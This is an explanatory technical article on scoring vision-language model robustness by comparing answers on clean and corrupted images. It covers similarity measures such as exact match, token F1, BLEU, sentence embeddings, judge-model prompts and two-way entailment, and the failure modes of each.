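# Agreement between a model's answers on clean and corrupted images as a robustness score

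## What an agreement score is and why it is used

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. Developers test these models mostly on sharp, well-lit pictures, but the pictures users send are often out of focus, dark, grainy or heavily compressed. Researchers call these degradations common corruptions. They aren't designed to fool the model, unlike adversarial attacks, in which an attacker searches for the pixel changes that do the most harm. Most test suites create common corruptions with software that adds blur, noise, fog or JPEG artefacts to clean photographs at a set strength, called the severity level.

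An agreement score measures how far a model's answers stay the same when its input images are corrupted. Suppose a photograph shows a bowl with three oranges on a table, and the question is "What is on the table?" The model answers "A bowl with three oranges" on the original image (the clean answer), "Three oranges in a bowl" on a slightly blurred copy, and "A bowl of apples" on a heavily blurred copy. Only the answer on the slightly blurred copy agrees with the clean answer, so the model agreed with itself in one case out of two. This kind of score is reference-free, meaning the tester compares the model's answers with each other and needs no correct answer written by a person.

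### The general formula

Write $f(I,q)$ for the answer of model $f$ to question $q$ about image $I$, and $T_{c,s}(I)$ for the image after corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Over $N$ images, a set $C$ of corruptions and a set $S$ of severities, the agreement score is

$$A(f)=\frac{1}{N\,|C|\,|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(I_i,q_i),\;f(T_{c,s}(I_i),q_i)\big)$$

where sim is a function that returns a high value (typically 1) for two answers that match and a low one (typically 0) for two that do not. If sim only checks whether the answers are identical, then $1-A$ is the share of flips, the cases in which the corrupted answer differs from the clean one.

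Anyone who uses the formula has to choose the corruptions, the similarity function and the averaging method, and each choice can change which model looks best.

The choice of corruptions varies a good deal. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the best-known set, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It has 15 types in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses 42 types at three severities plus seven on-or-off transformations such as flipping the image, for 133 settings in all. *R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 33 types at three strengths. As well as corrupting images in software, Li, Zhang and colleagues drove a robot with a camera through real scenes and took each photograph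 twice, once cleanly and once with an obstacle on the lens or the camera shaking. Most of the 20 models they tested did worse on corruptions that arise in the scene or the camera than on those from later processing, so a suite made only of software filters would probably have overstated the models' robustness.

The similarity function can range from an exact match of the wording to a check by another language model of whether two answers mean the same thing. In the oranges example, an exact match would count "Three oranges in a bowl" as a change, but a comparison of meaning would not.

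Averaging over corruptions can give a misleading picture of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but nobody has good figures for that, and in practice benchmarks tend to weight every corruption and severity equally. Saxena and colleagues found that severity levels are not comparable across corruptions, which makes equal weighting a bigger problem. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, low-severity glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while a high-severity change in brightness lowered it by 1.6. For those nine models, about 65 to 90% of the low-severity settings lowered accuracy by a point or less, but each model's worst setting lowered it by 26 to 34 points. These are accuracy figures, but a mean agreement score would hide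 a rare large drop in the same way.

### Why testers want a score without correct answers

Many requests to a vision-language model have more than one correct answer. For example, two people can caption the same photograph differently and both be right. Testers have long scored a model's caption by counting the words and phrases it shares with human reference captions. Li and colleagues decided against these measures for R-Bench because they tend to penalise errors more than they reward correct content, so a strong model that gives a fuller answer can score lower. Even with human-written references, they used a language model to grade the captions point by point, five times per sample.

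Writing reference answers is also slow. R-Bench uses 1,485 question-answer pairs about clean images, and its experts had to inspect the images, answer the existing questions and rewrite any they could not answer correctly.

The strongest practical case for an agreement score is that it lets people test a model on their own images without labels. A hospital or a factory may have thousands of photographs and no labels for them. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepBench, a tool for this situation. The user describes the setting in words, a language model (GPT-4o by default) picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list, and DeepBench counts how often they change the tested model's prediction. The tested models were classifiers that match an image to one of a fixed set of labels, which is a simpler case than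 models that write free text. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) covers free-text models with MMCBench, which scores them by the self-consistency of their outputs under corruption.

### Measures that need correct answers

The alternative to an agreement score is to check every answer against a label and measure how much accuracy falls on corrupted images. The simplest version is the accuracy drop, $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}$, which Saxena and colleagues report in percentage points.

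A drop of ten points means something different for a model that starts at 90% than for one that starts at 30%, so other benchmarks divide by the starting level. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines a MultiModal Impact score, $(s_c-s_p)/s_c$, where $s_c$ is the score on clean inputs and $s_p$ the score on perturbed ones. One minus this quantity is the relative accuracy, which is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. By this measure, a model that loses a smaller share of its clean score is more robust, even if another model still scores higher on the corrupted images. A model that does badly on all images can therefore seem robust because its score has little room to fall. The results table in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives a relative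 robustness percentage beside each clean score, with high percentages struck out for models whose performance is quite low.

Random guessing makes the problem worse on multiple-choice tests. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChEF*, an evaluation framework for multimodal models, therefore subtract the accuracy of guessing from both sides of the ratio:

$$\mathrm{RRM}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

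The paper's own results on clean images suggest how much this matters. Kosmos-2 scored 32.82% on MMBench, where random choice gives 27.57%. If a corruption reduced the model to guessing, its relative accuracy would still be 0.84, while its RRM would be 0. On ScienceQA, Kosmos-2 scored 34.60%, below the 35.80% for guessing, so the denominator of RRM is negative and the measure loses its meaning.

Saxena and colleagues replace the guessing rate with the model's accuracy when the image is removed. They divide the accuracy drop by the visual gain, which is clean accuracy minus no-image accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, the visual gain was 48.2 points on MMBench and 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test that relies on reasoning. A five-point drop would remove about a tenth of the image's contribution on MMBench and 70% on MMMU-Pro.

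ImageNet-C has its own measure, the mean corruption error. For each corruption $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates $E$ over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of the 15 values, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps hard corruptions such as fog from dominating easy ones such as brightness. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7%, against 100% for AlexNet by definition. Much of that improvement came from ResNet-50 being a better classifier on all images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, robustness seemed, if anything, to decline from AlexNet to ResNet.

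R-Bench combines both families. Its absolute robustness is the ordinary score on corrupted images, checked against the reference answer. Its relative robustness is a product:

$$R_r=\mathrm{Score}(\text{reference},\text{clean answer})\cdot\mathrm{Score}(\text{clean answer},\text{corrupted answer})$$

The second factor is an agreement score, and the first weights it by how correct the clean answer was. On a multiple-choice question, where R-Bench scores each factor 0 or 1, a model earns the point only if it answers correctly on the clean image and gives the same answer on the corrupted one. Li and colleagues added the first factor because a model that repeats the same mistake gets a perfect agreement score, so they regard agreement alone as a measure of similarity, not robustness. Their two measures, absolute and relative robustness, rank models differently. Among the 20 models, all from 2024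 or earlier, MiniCPM ranked eighth in absolute robustness and seventeenth in relative robustness, while mPLUG-Owl3 ranked eleventh and third.

### Where the idea came from

Counting changed answers predates the vision-language models discussed here. In the same 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich also introduced ImageNet-P, a dataset that turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. A classifier's flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which its label changes. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, they compared each noisy frame with the clean image. One minus that flip probability is the agreement formula above with exact match as the similarity. They kept the changes tiny so that each frame was still a good picture and the classifier's label should not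 change. Agreement scores for vision-language models usually use blur and noise strong enough to hide things, which weakens the assumption that the answer should stay the same.

Software engineers had met the same difficulty earlier. Ordinary testing requires an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking how several outputs relate to each other instead. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link can be travelled in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester swaps the two ends and runs the program again. In the paper, a faulty program returns a distance of 34 for a route from c to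 a, and the reversed query exposes the fault.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes metamorphic testing as a fixed routine of generating a source input, deriving a follow-up input from it, running the program on both, and checking whether the outputs stand in the expected relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) applies the method to image captioning software. An agreement score fits the same routine closely. The clean image is the source input, the corrupted copy is the follow-up, and the expected relation is that the two answers mean the same thing.

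Comparing answers on clean and blurred images is a weaker test for two reasons. First, the relation between the two distances is a mathematical fact, but the assumption that blur does not change the answer holds only while the relevant detail stays visible. Second, Chen and colleagues expected a faulty program to go wrong differently on the reversed query, so comparing the two runs would reveal the fault. A vision-language model that misreads a picture may well misread the blurred copy in the same way.

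### Five images, two models

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two models answer one question about each of five photographs, first on the clean image and then on a blurred copy.

| Correct answer | Model A, clean | Model A, blurred | Model B, clean | Model B, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three oranges | four | four | three | three |
| red bus | red | red | red | red |
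| cat on the sofa | dog | dog | cat | cat |
| man with an umbrella | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella | cane |
| clock at ten past two | noon | noon | ten past ten | ten past two |

Model A never changes its answer, so its agreement score is 5 out of 5, or 1.0. Model B changes two answers and scores 0.6. But B is more accurate on the blurred images, with four of five correct (80%) to A's two (40%). The accuracy drop is zero for both models, since A's answers stay the same and B gets the umbrella wrong after blurring but the clock right. Relative accuracy is therefore 1.0 for both. R-Bench's relative robustness, which counts only correct answers that don't change, is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

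Model B's luck with the clock is not far-fetched. Li and colleagues saw a few models do better as corruption grew stronger.

The measures can also disagree in real cases. Koddenbrock and colleagues compared three image classifiers, CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six settings. In five of them, CLIP had the lowest corruption error and also changed its predictions least often. In the sixth, street scenes from a driving dataset, CLIP still had the lowest corruption error but changed its predictions most often. ALIGN changed its predictions 0.91 times as often as CLIP, and SigLIP 0.88 times as often. Someone who had only unlabelled street images would have ranked CLIP last, based on how often its predictions changed.

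## Comparing two answers by exact wording, shared words or sentence vectors

The agreement formula leaves open how to decide whether two answers match. The cheapest methods use neither human graders nor a second language model. They compare the text of the two answers, the words they share, or vectors that a neural network computes from each answer. Three invented pairs show how differently these methods behave. The clean answer is always "Two people are crossing the road", and the corrupted answer is one of the following:

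- a paraphrase, "A pair of pedestrians cross the street"
- a changed count, "Three people are crossing the road"
- a negation, "Two people are not crossing the road"

Only the paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a good similarity function would score it near 1 and the other two near 0.

### Exact match, on the whole text or on the final answer

The strictest method gives 1 to identical texts and 0 to everything else. Testers usually convert both texts to lower case and remove punctuation first, a step written here as norm:

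$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{exact}}(a,b)=\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{norm}(a)=\mathrm{norm}(b)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All three pairs score 0.

Exact match can count a rewording as a change, as with the bowl of oranges, but it never counts a change of meaning as a match. The share of non-matches is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers whose meaning changed. This limit is tight if the model replies only with "yes", "no" or an option letter, but it is nearly useless for captions, because any two captions of several sentences will differ somewhere.

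Models often wrap a short answer in a sentence. A model might write "The answer is (B)" for the clean image and "B, because the sign is red" for the blurred one. Testers handle this by extracting the final answer with a function $g$, usually a set of text patterns, and comparing only what it returns:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{extracted}}(a,b)=\mathbf{1}\big[g(a)=g(b)\big]$$

The score now also depends on the quality of $g$. Suppose the question is "How many people are crossing the road?" and $g$ returns the first number word in the answer. The changed count correctly scores 0, since "three" differs from "two". The paraphrase also scores 0 unless the tester adds a rule for "a pair", which is not a number word. The negation scores 1, because $g$ returns "two" for both answers and ignores "not". Extraction can also fail on both answers, for example when the model refuses to answer. Code that compares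 two empty results will count them as a match, so reporting failed extractions separately is safer.

### Counting shared words

Word-overlap measures give partial credit. Token F1 is the simplest. A token here is just a word, and the score is the number of shared words, doubled and divided by the total length of both answers:

$$F_1(a,b)=\frac{2\,|a\cap b|}{|a|+|b|}$$

The clean answer has six words. The paraphrase has seven and shares only "the", so it scores 2/13, or 0.15. The answer with the changed count shares five of its six words and scores 10/12, or 0.83. The negation contains every word of the clean answer plus "not" and scores 12/13, or 0.92, so the scores rank the three answers in the reverse of the right order.

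The error gets worse when answers follow a template. "There is a dog on the sofa" and "There is a laptop on the desk" share five of seven words and score 0.71, although they name different objects in different places. Cleaning the text first doesn't fix the problem. Removing "a" and "the" lowers the score for the paraphrase of the road scene to 0. Reducing words to their stems matches "cross" with "crossing" and raises the paraphrase's score to 0.31, still far below the score for the changed count.

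BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers developed to score translations and summaries against human references, also look at word order. In agreement scoring the clean answer $a$ takes the place of the human reference, and the corrupted answer $b$ is the text to score. BLEU uses $p_n$, the share of $n$-word sequences in $b$ that also occur in $a$, for $n$ from 1 to 4, and a penalty for answers shorter than the reference:

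$$\mathrm{BLEU}(a,b)=\min\!\big(1,\,e^{\,1-|a|/|b|}\big)\cdot\Big(\prod_{n=1}^{4}p_n\Big)^{1/4}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}(a,b)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

The three pairs score as follows. The extraction row uses the rule that takes the first number word.

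| Method | Paraphrase | Changed count | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extracted number | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token F1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| BLEU, single words only | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| BLEU, up to four words | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Same meaning? | yes | no | no |

Every overlap measure ranks the changed count above the paraphrase. Four-word BLEU gives the negation a 0 only because of where "not" falls. The word splits the sentence into two runs of three shared words, so no four-word sequence matches. Any other word in the same place, such as "slowly", would also produce a 0. Short answers often cause this, so BLEU's designers pooled the counts over a whole collection of texts before multiplying. Testers who average BLEU over single short answers usually add a small smoothing constant, which then affects the result.

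BLEU also depends on which answer is the reference. If the corrupted answer is just "Two people" and the clean answer is the reference, single-word BLEU is 0.14, because every word matches but the length penalty is severe. If the corrupted answer is the reference, it is 0.33. Token F1 and ROUGE-L give the same value either way, which suits comparisons where neither answer is the reference.

These measures are more naturally used with human references. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a visual tool that tracks six scores, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and SPICE, as corruption gets stronger. They tested BLIP-2, a captioning model, on 16 corruptions at five severities, and compared each caption with human captions of the same photograph. Several references give a paraphrase more chances to match, since one of the human writers may have chosen the same words. An agreement score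 uses only the clean answer as a reference, so it penalises rewording more.

An incomplete reference can make a correct answer look wrong, whether the reference is a human caption or the model's answer on the clean image. Wang and colleagues describe a street photograph whose human caption mentions the buildings, the lanes and light traffic but not the car, so a model that correctly reports a car is counted as making an error. They corrected such cases by using CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared vector space, to check the disputed object against the image. Similarly, when the clean answer is the reference, the score can penalise the answer on the corrupted image for a true detail that the clean answer omitted.

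SPICE comes closer to comparing meaning. It turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations and counts the matches. If its parser extracts people, road, two people, and people crossing the road from the clean answer, an answer that changes only the count matches three of the four items. This isolates the error to one item, but the averaged score still gives the answer most of the credit.

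### Sentence vectors

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, such that texts with related content point in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors $e(a)$ and $e(b)$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(b)\rVert}$$

Comparing sentence vectors largely solves the problem of rewording, since "pedestrians" and "people" have similar vectors despite being different words. But two sentences can have similar vectors because they share a topic, even if their meanings differ. A negated sentence, for example, has almost the same topic as the original.

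Cosine similarities depend on the encoder and can't be worked out by hand for the road scene, but Cao (2025) measured them for a comparable trio of sentences in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. The original is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and the third sentence negates the original. Human raters scored the paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.96 out of 1. Of nine widely used encoders, eight rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both 0.95. The widest gap came from gte-base, with 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.94 for the negation.

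Cao then ran the test on a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, comparing each sentence with its partner and with an automatic negation of itself. For pairs that people rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the encoders put the negation closer than the partner in 51.57% of cases on average. For pairs rated above 0.8, which are near-paraphrases, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases, but the negation was still closer in nearly a quarter. An agreement score built on such an encoder will therefore sometimes be higher when the answer on the corrupted image contradicts the clean answer than when it paraphrases it.

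How far negating an answer moves its sentence vector depends mostly on the encoder's training data. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) changed one word in each of 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments, or negated the sentence, and measured how far the vectors of 60 encoders moved. The paired sentences share about 93% of their words. Negation hardly moved the vectors of encoders trained only to match questions with answers, perhaps because a negated answer still answers the same question. It strongly moved the vectors of encoders trained largely on sentence pairs labelled as contradicting or implying each other, including Sentence-T5, the family from which MMCBench takes its text encoder. Encoders trained on a mixture of 32 datasets, in which such labelled pairs made up only 0.24%, mostly rated a negated sentence as more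 similar to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym.

An encoder that does well on the usual benchmarks may still miss negation. Chiang and colleagues found two encoders with nearly equal average scores on standard similarity tests (81.07 and 81.12), but the first rated sentences and their negations as very similar and the second did not. Anyone choosing an encoder for an agreement score would learn more by testing it on a few negated and reworded answers than by checking a leaderboard.

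### Numbers and swapped details

Counts are among the details that blur and noise are most likely to change, and encoders represent them poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders on 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An encoder was right if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built on large language models did somewhat better than older ones (56% against 51%). On single-digit whole numbers, which are the most common kind in captions, the average was 55.9% and the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reached 62.5%.

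This test is harder than an agreement score requires. To pass, the encoder's vectors have to reflect that 20 is more than 15, while an agreement score needs only a noticeable distance between "two people" and "three people". Still, the result suggests that numbers have little influence on a sentence's vector, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards similarity at the level of whole sentences and paragraphs.

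A test on image captions matches the road example more closely. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, collected 4,757 trios made of two correct captions in different words, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and a wrong caption $N$ that reuses most of the words of $P_1$. One wrong caption puts a tractor and two boats "far from the water" when the correct captions put them beside it. In the text-only version, an encoder scores a hit if the two correct captions are closer to each other than either is to the wrong one:

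$$\cos(P_1,P_2)>\max\big(\cos(N,P_1),\,\cos(N,P_2)\big)$$

Vision-language models did best when the wrong caption named a different object and worst when it swapped two objects or two attributes, which changes only the word order. On most types of error, the best models trailed human judges by 10 to 50 percentage points. Dumpala and colleagues identified the text encoders as the main bottleneck. Even leading text-only models tended to pick the caption with more shared words, so sentence vectors share some of token F1's weakness.

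### CLIP's text encoder

Testers use CLIP to compare a caption with an image as well as with another caption. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, gave CLIP an image and four captions to choose from. On one dataset, CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when that caption stated what the image contained, but 3% of the time when it stated what the image did not contain. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Models mostly chose captions saying that a visible object was absent. If "not" has little effect on the comparison, "This image does not include a dog" is a good match for a picture of a dog. Larger versions of CLIP, up to seven times the size, did no better, and neither did newer models of the same kind.

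Two papers from 2026 attribute problems with negation to how the vectors are compared, not to information missing from the encoder. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier, reading the fourth layer of CLIP's text encoder, told original captions from negated ones with at least 99% accuracy. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that the word "not" shifts the final vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the original and shifted vectors have equal length, their cosine similarity is still $1-0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95.

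So a tester could in principle train a small classifier on the vectors to detect negation, but this would require labelled examples. Cao tried a simpler method, which gives more weight to the vector dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. It improved the handling of negation, but Cao recommends it only for tasks where negation matters, and the original vectors for other tasks.

### Long captions

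Small errors change the cosine even less when the answer is long. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a 40-odd-word sentence about grants for former Fulbright scholars is changed from "may be available" to "may very well be available", and the cosine between the two versions is 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

MMCBench had a related difficulty with speech. To test text-to-speech systems, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the input text, transcribed the resulting speech and compared transcripts by embedding similarity. They noted that the transcripts might differ by only a few characters or words, and that their similarity model is probably more sensitive to meaning than to such small changes. They plan to look for more sensitive measures. All 14 systems in their results scored between 0.84 and 0.90 of the maximum. The systems may be that similar, but a measure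 that is not very sensitive to small errors would also give them similar scores.

Encoders also have a maximum input length and ignore any text beyond it. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, where a token here is a word or a piece of one. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) estimates this at about three or four sentences. Traditional captions fit easily, averaging 13.5 tokens in COCO, a standard caption dataset. Detailed captions are often too long, averaging 141.5 tokens in DOCCI, a set of dense descriptions, and 168.6 in a large set of machine-written ones. *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) collected human descriptions that averaged 1,279 tokens per image. In samples of 100,000 long machine-written captions, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that practically all exceeded the limits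 of CLIP and of SigLIP 2, a newer model that reads 64 tokens. Between 22 and 40% exceeded even the 248-token limit of LongCLIP, which researchers had extended to read longer captions.

CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens. If a corrupted image's caption repeats the first four sentences of the clean one and adds a fire engine that isn't in the image in the fifth, the two captions will have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 whenever the first four sentences fill that limit.

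Even within the limit, the position of words affects the text vector. *Long-CLIP* (2024) gave CLIP progressively longer captions and measured how often it found the matching image. Accuracy grew only slowly after about 20 tokens, which suggests that CLIP makes little use of later text. Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of DOCCI captions, which are well within the limit, and placed copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. Retrieval got worse for all four models they tested. Swapping the two sentences lowered SigLIP 2's retrieval accuracy by 8.5%. These experiments match captions to images rather than to each other, but they use the same text vectors, so an agreement score may drop when a model describes the same scene in a different order and may miss an error near the end.

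A caption that exceeds the encoder's input limit can be split into pieces and the vectors averaged, but *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* cites evidence that this works badly for long descriptions. The paper instead uses a language model to summarise each description until it fits, and warns that the summaries may contain errors and omit detail. In an agreement score, summaries add another source of difference between the two answers. Using an encoder with a higher limit, or comparing the answers sentence by sentence, seems safer.

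### From pairs to one number

With a similarity for every pair, the tester still has to combine them, and there are three common ways. The mean similarity is the formula from the previous section. The share of flips first turns each similarity into same or different with a threshold $\tau$. Writing $\mathrm{sim}_{i,k}$ for the similarity on image $i$ and corrupted copy $k$, with $N$ images and $K$ copies of each:

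$$F=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}_{i,k}<\tau\big]$$

The share of images that flip at least once counts an image if any of its copies falls below the threshold:

$$F_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\,\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}_{i,k}<\tau\big]$$

Two hypothetical models, C and D, answer questions about four images and three corrupted copies of each. Model C repeats its clean-image answer exactly on every copy of three images, but scores 0.1 for agreement on all three copies of the fourth. Model D repeats its clean-image answer on two copies of every image and scores 0.7 on the third.

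| Measure | Model C | Model D | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.78 | 0.90 | D |
| Share of flips, $\tau=0.8$ | 25% | 33% | C |
| Images that flip at least once, $\tau=0.8$ | 25% | 100% | C |
| Share of flips, $\tau=0.6$ | 25% | 0% | D |

Whether D's 0.7 stands for harmless rewording or a changed fact decides which model is better, and none of the averages can settle that.

The share of images that flip at least once can rise but never fall as the tester adds corruptions. If each corrupted copy had an independent 5% chance of a flip, 54% of images would flip at least once with 15 copies and 98% with the 75 copies of ImageNet-C. Real flips cluster on difficult images, so the share grows more slowly, but it still can't be interpreted without the number of copies. This measure suits settings where a single unstable answer is a serious problem. The plain share of flips describes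 the typical case better.

A cosine threshold can't always separate a paraphrase from a negation. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) describes the usual rule, which accepts two texts as equivalent when their cosine is at least $\tau$, and lists near-misses that the rule should reject: a modifier attached to the wrong noun, swapped roles, and negation. In Cao's polar bear example, gte-base gives the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. A threshold of 0.82 or below accepts both, one above 0.94 rejects both, and anything in between accepts only the negation.

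Thresholds also don't carry over from one encoder to another. For sentence pairs that people rated as nearly unrelated, most of the encoders Cao tested gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave between 0.6 and 1. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by measuring the average cosine of random sentence pairs, $\cos_{\text{avg}}$, and rescaling:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\cos-\cos_{\text{avg}}}{1-\cos_{\text{avg}}}$$

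After rescaling, a cosine of 0.94 becomes 0.80 for an encoder whose random pairs average 0.7, and 0.93 for one whose random pairs average 0.1. This makes encoders easier to compare but leaves the order of the pairs unchanged, so a negation that scored above a paraphrase still does. The more dependable way to set $\tau$ is to have people mark a few hundred pairs of the tested model's own answers as same or different, then count the errors at each threshold. If every threshold gives too many errors, the encoder is unsuitable for those answers.

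## Asking a judge model whether two answers mean the same

Word overlap penalises rewording, and sentence vectors often miss a changed number or a "not". A language model used to compare two answers, called a judge, can do so more carefully because the tester can tell it which differences matter.

The tester collects the clean answer and the corrupted answer to the same question, puts the question and both answers into a fixed prompt, and sends it to the judge. The judge returns a verdict, which the tester converts to a number, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". This number takes the place of sim in the agreement formula. A suitable prompt might read:

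> Below are a question about a picture and two answers to it. Do the answers give the same information? Ignore differences in wording. Reply "no" if they disagree about an object, a number, a colour, a place or an action, if one denies what the other states, or if one leaves out something the question asks for. Otherwise reply "yes".
>
> Question: [question]
>
> First answer: [answer]
>
> Second answer: [answer]

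The prompt is better without a label showing which answer belongs to the corrupted image, since the label may bias the judge against that answer. A judge that follows the prompt returns "yes" for the paraphrase of the road scene and "no" for the changed count and the negation, which is right in all three cases.

Some testers ask the judge for a graded verdict. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the judge labels each pair as same, related or unrelated. A synonym or a more specific term counts as the same, while a category or an association counts only as related. Others ask for a rating from 0 to 10, but a quality rating doesn't measure equivalence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had GPT-4o rate the quality of responses to degraded images and, separately, decide whether each was strictly equivalent to a reference caption. When a sign in the image was barely visible, most responses rated above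 7 for quality failed the equivalence test.

The prompt must also specify how to treat extra detail. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, uses a prompt that allows extra detail unless it contradicts the other answer or changes the result. Under the same prompt, a missing or different value makes the answers different. In an agreement score, neither answer is known to be correct, so the same detail can count as extra in one answer or missing from the other. If blur makes a model report "two people and a dog" instead of "two people", a judge with *MemDoctor*'s instructions might well accept the invented dog as extra detail.

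The judge's verdict can also depend on the question. If the question is "What are the people doing?", a judge could reasonably label "Two people are crossing the road" and "Three people are crossing the road" as the same, because both give the answer "crossing the road". A tester who wants to catch the miscount has to prompt the judge to compare everything the answers state, not just the part that answers the question.

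Judging every pair can get expensive, since 1,000 images in the 75 corrupted versions used by ImageNet-C give 75,000 pairs. *MemDoctor* calls its judge only if a simple rule hasn't already matched the answers. The rule accepts two answers if one contains the other, or if their token F1 is at least 0.6 after removing the question's words. This would be risky for an agreement score because the rule can match answers that differ in meaning. The question "What is happening here?" shares no words with the road answers, so the rule would match both the changed count (F1 0.83) and the negation (F1 0.92) without calling the judge. Skipping the judge only for identical answers avoids this.

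### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers mean the same if each entails the other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied this test to answers from text-only language models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first answer entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judge needs the question because "Paris" alone isn't a statement, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

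The table shows the test applied to the road scene, where the clean answer is "Two people are crossing the road". The last row adds a case where the answer on the corrupted image is vaguer than the clean answer.

| Corrupted answer | Clean entails corrupted | Corrupted entails clean | Same meaning under the two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pair of pedestrians cross the street | yes | yes | yes |
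| Three people are crossing the road | no | yes | no |
| Two people are not crossing the road | no | no | no |
| People are crossing the road | yes | no | no |

Testing only whether the corrupted answer entails the clean one would accept a change from two people crossing to three, because if three people are crossing, then two are. Testing only whether the clean answer entails the corrupted one would accept a vaguer corrupted answer. The two-way test rejects both, but it is sometimes too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television service was launched, their method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, although the difference probably didn't matter.

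The entailment test doesn't require a large judge. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared human groupings of answers with those from a language model, a smaller model trained on entailment, and a method based on embeddings. None of the three methods did best on every measure.

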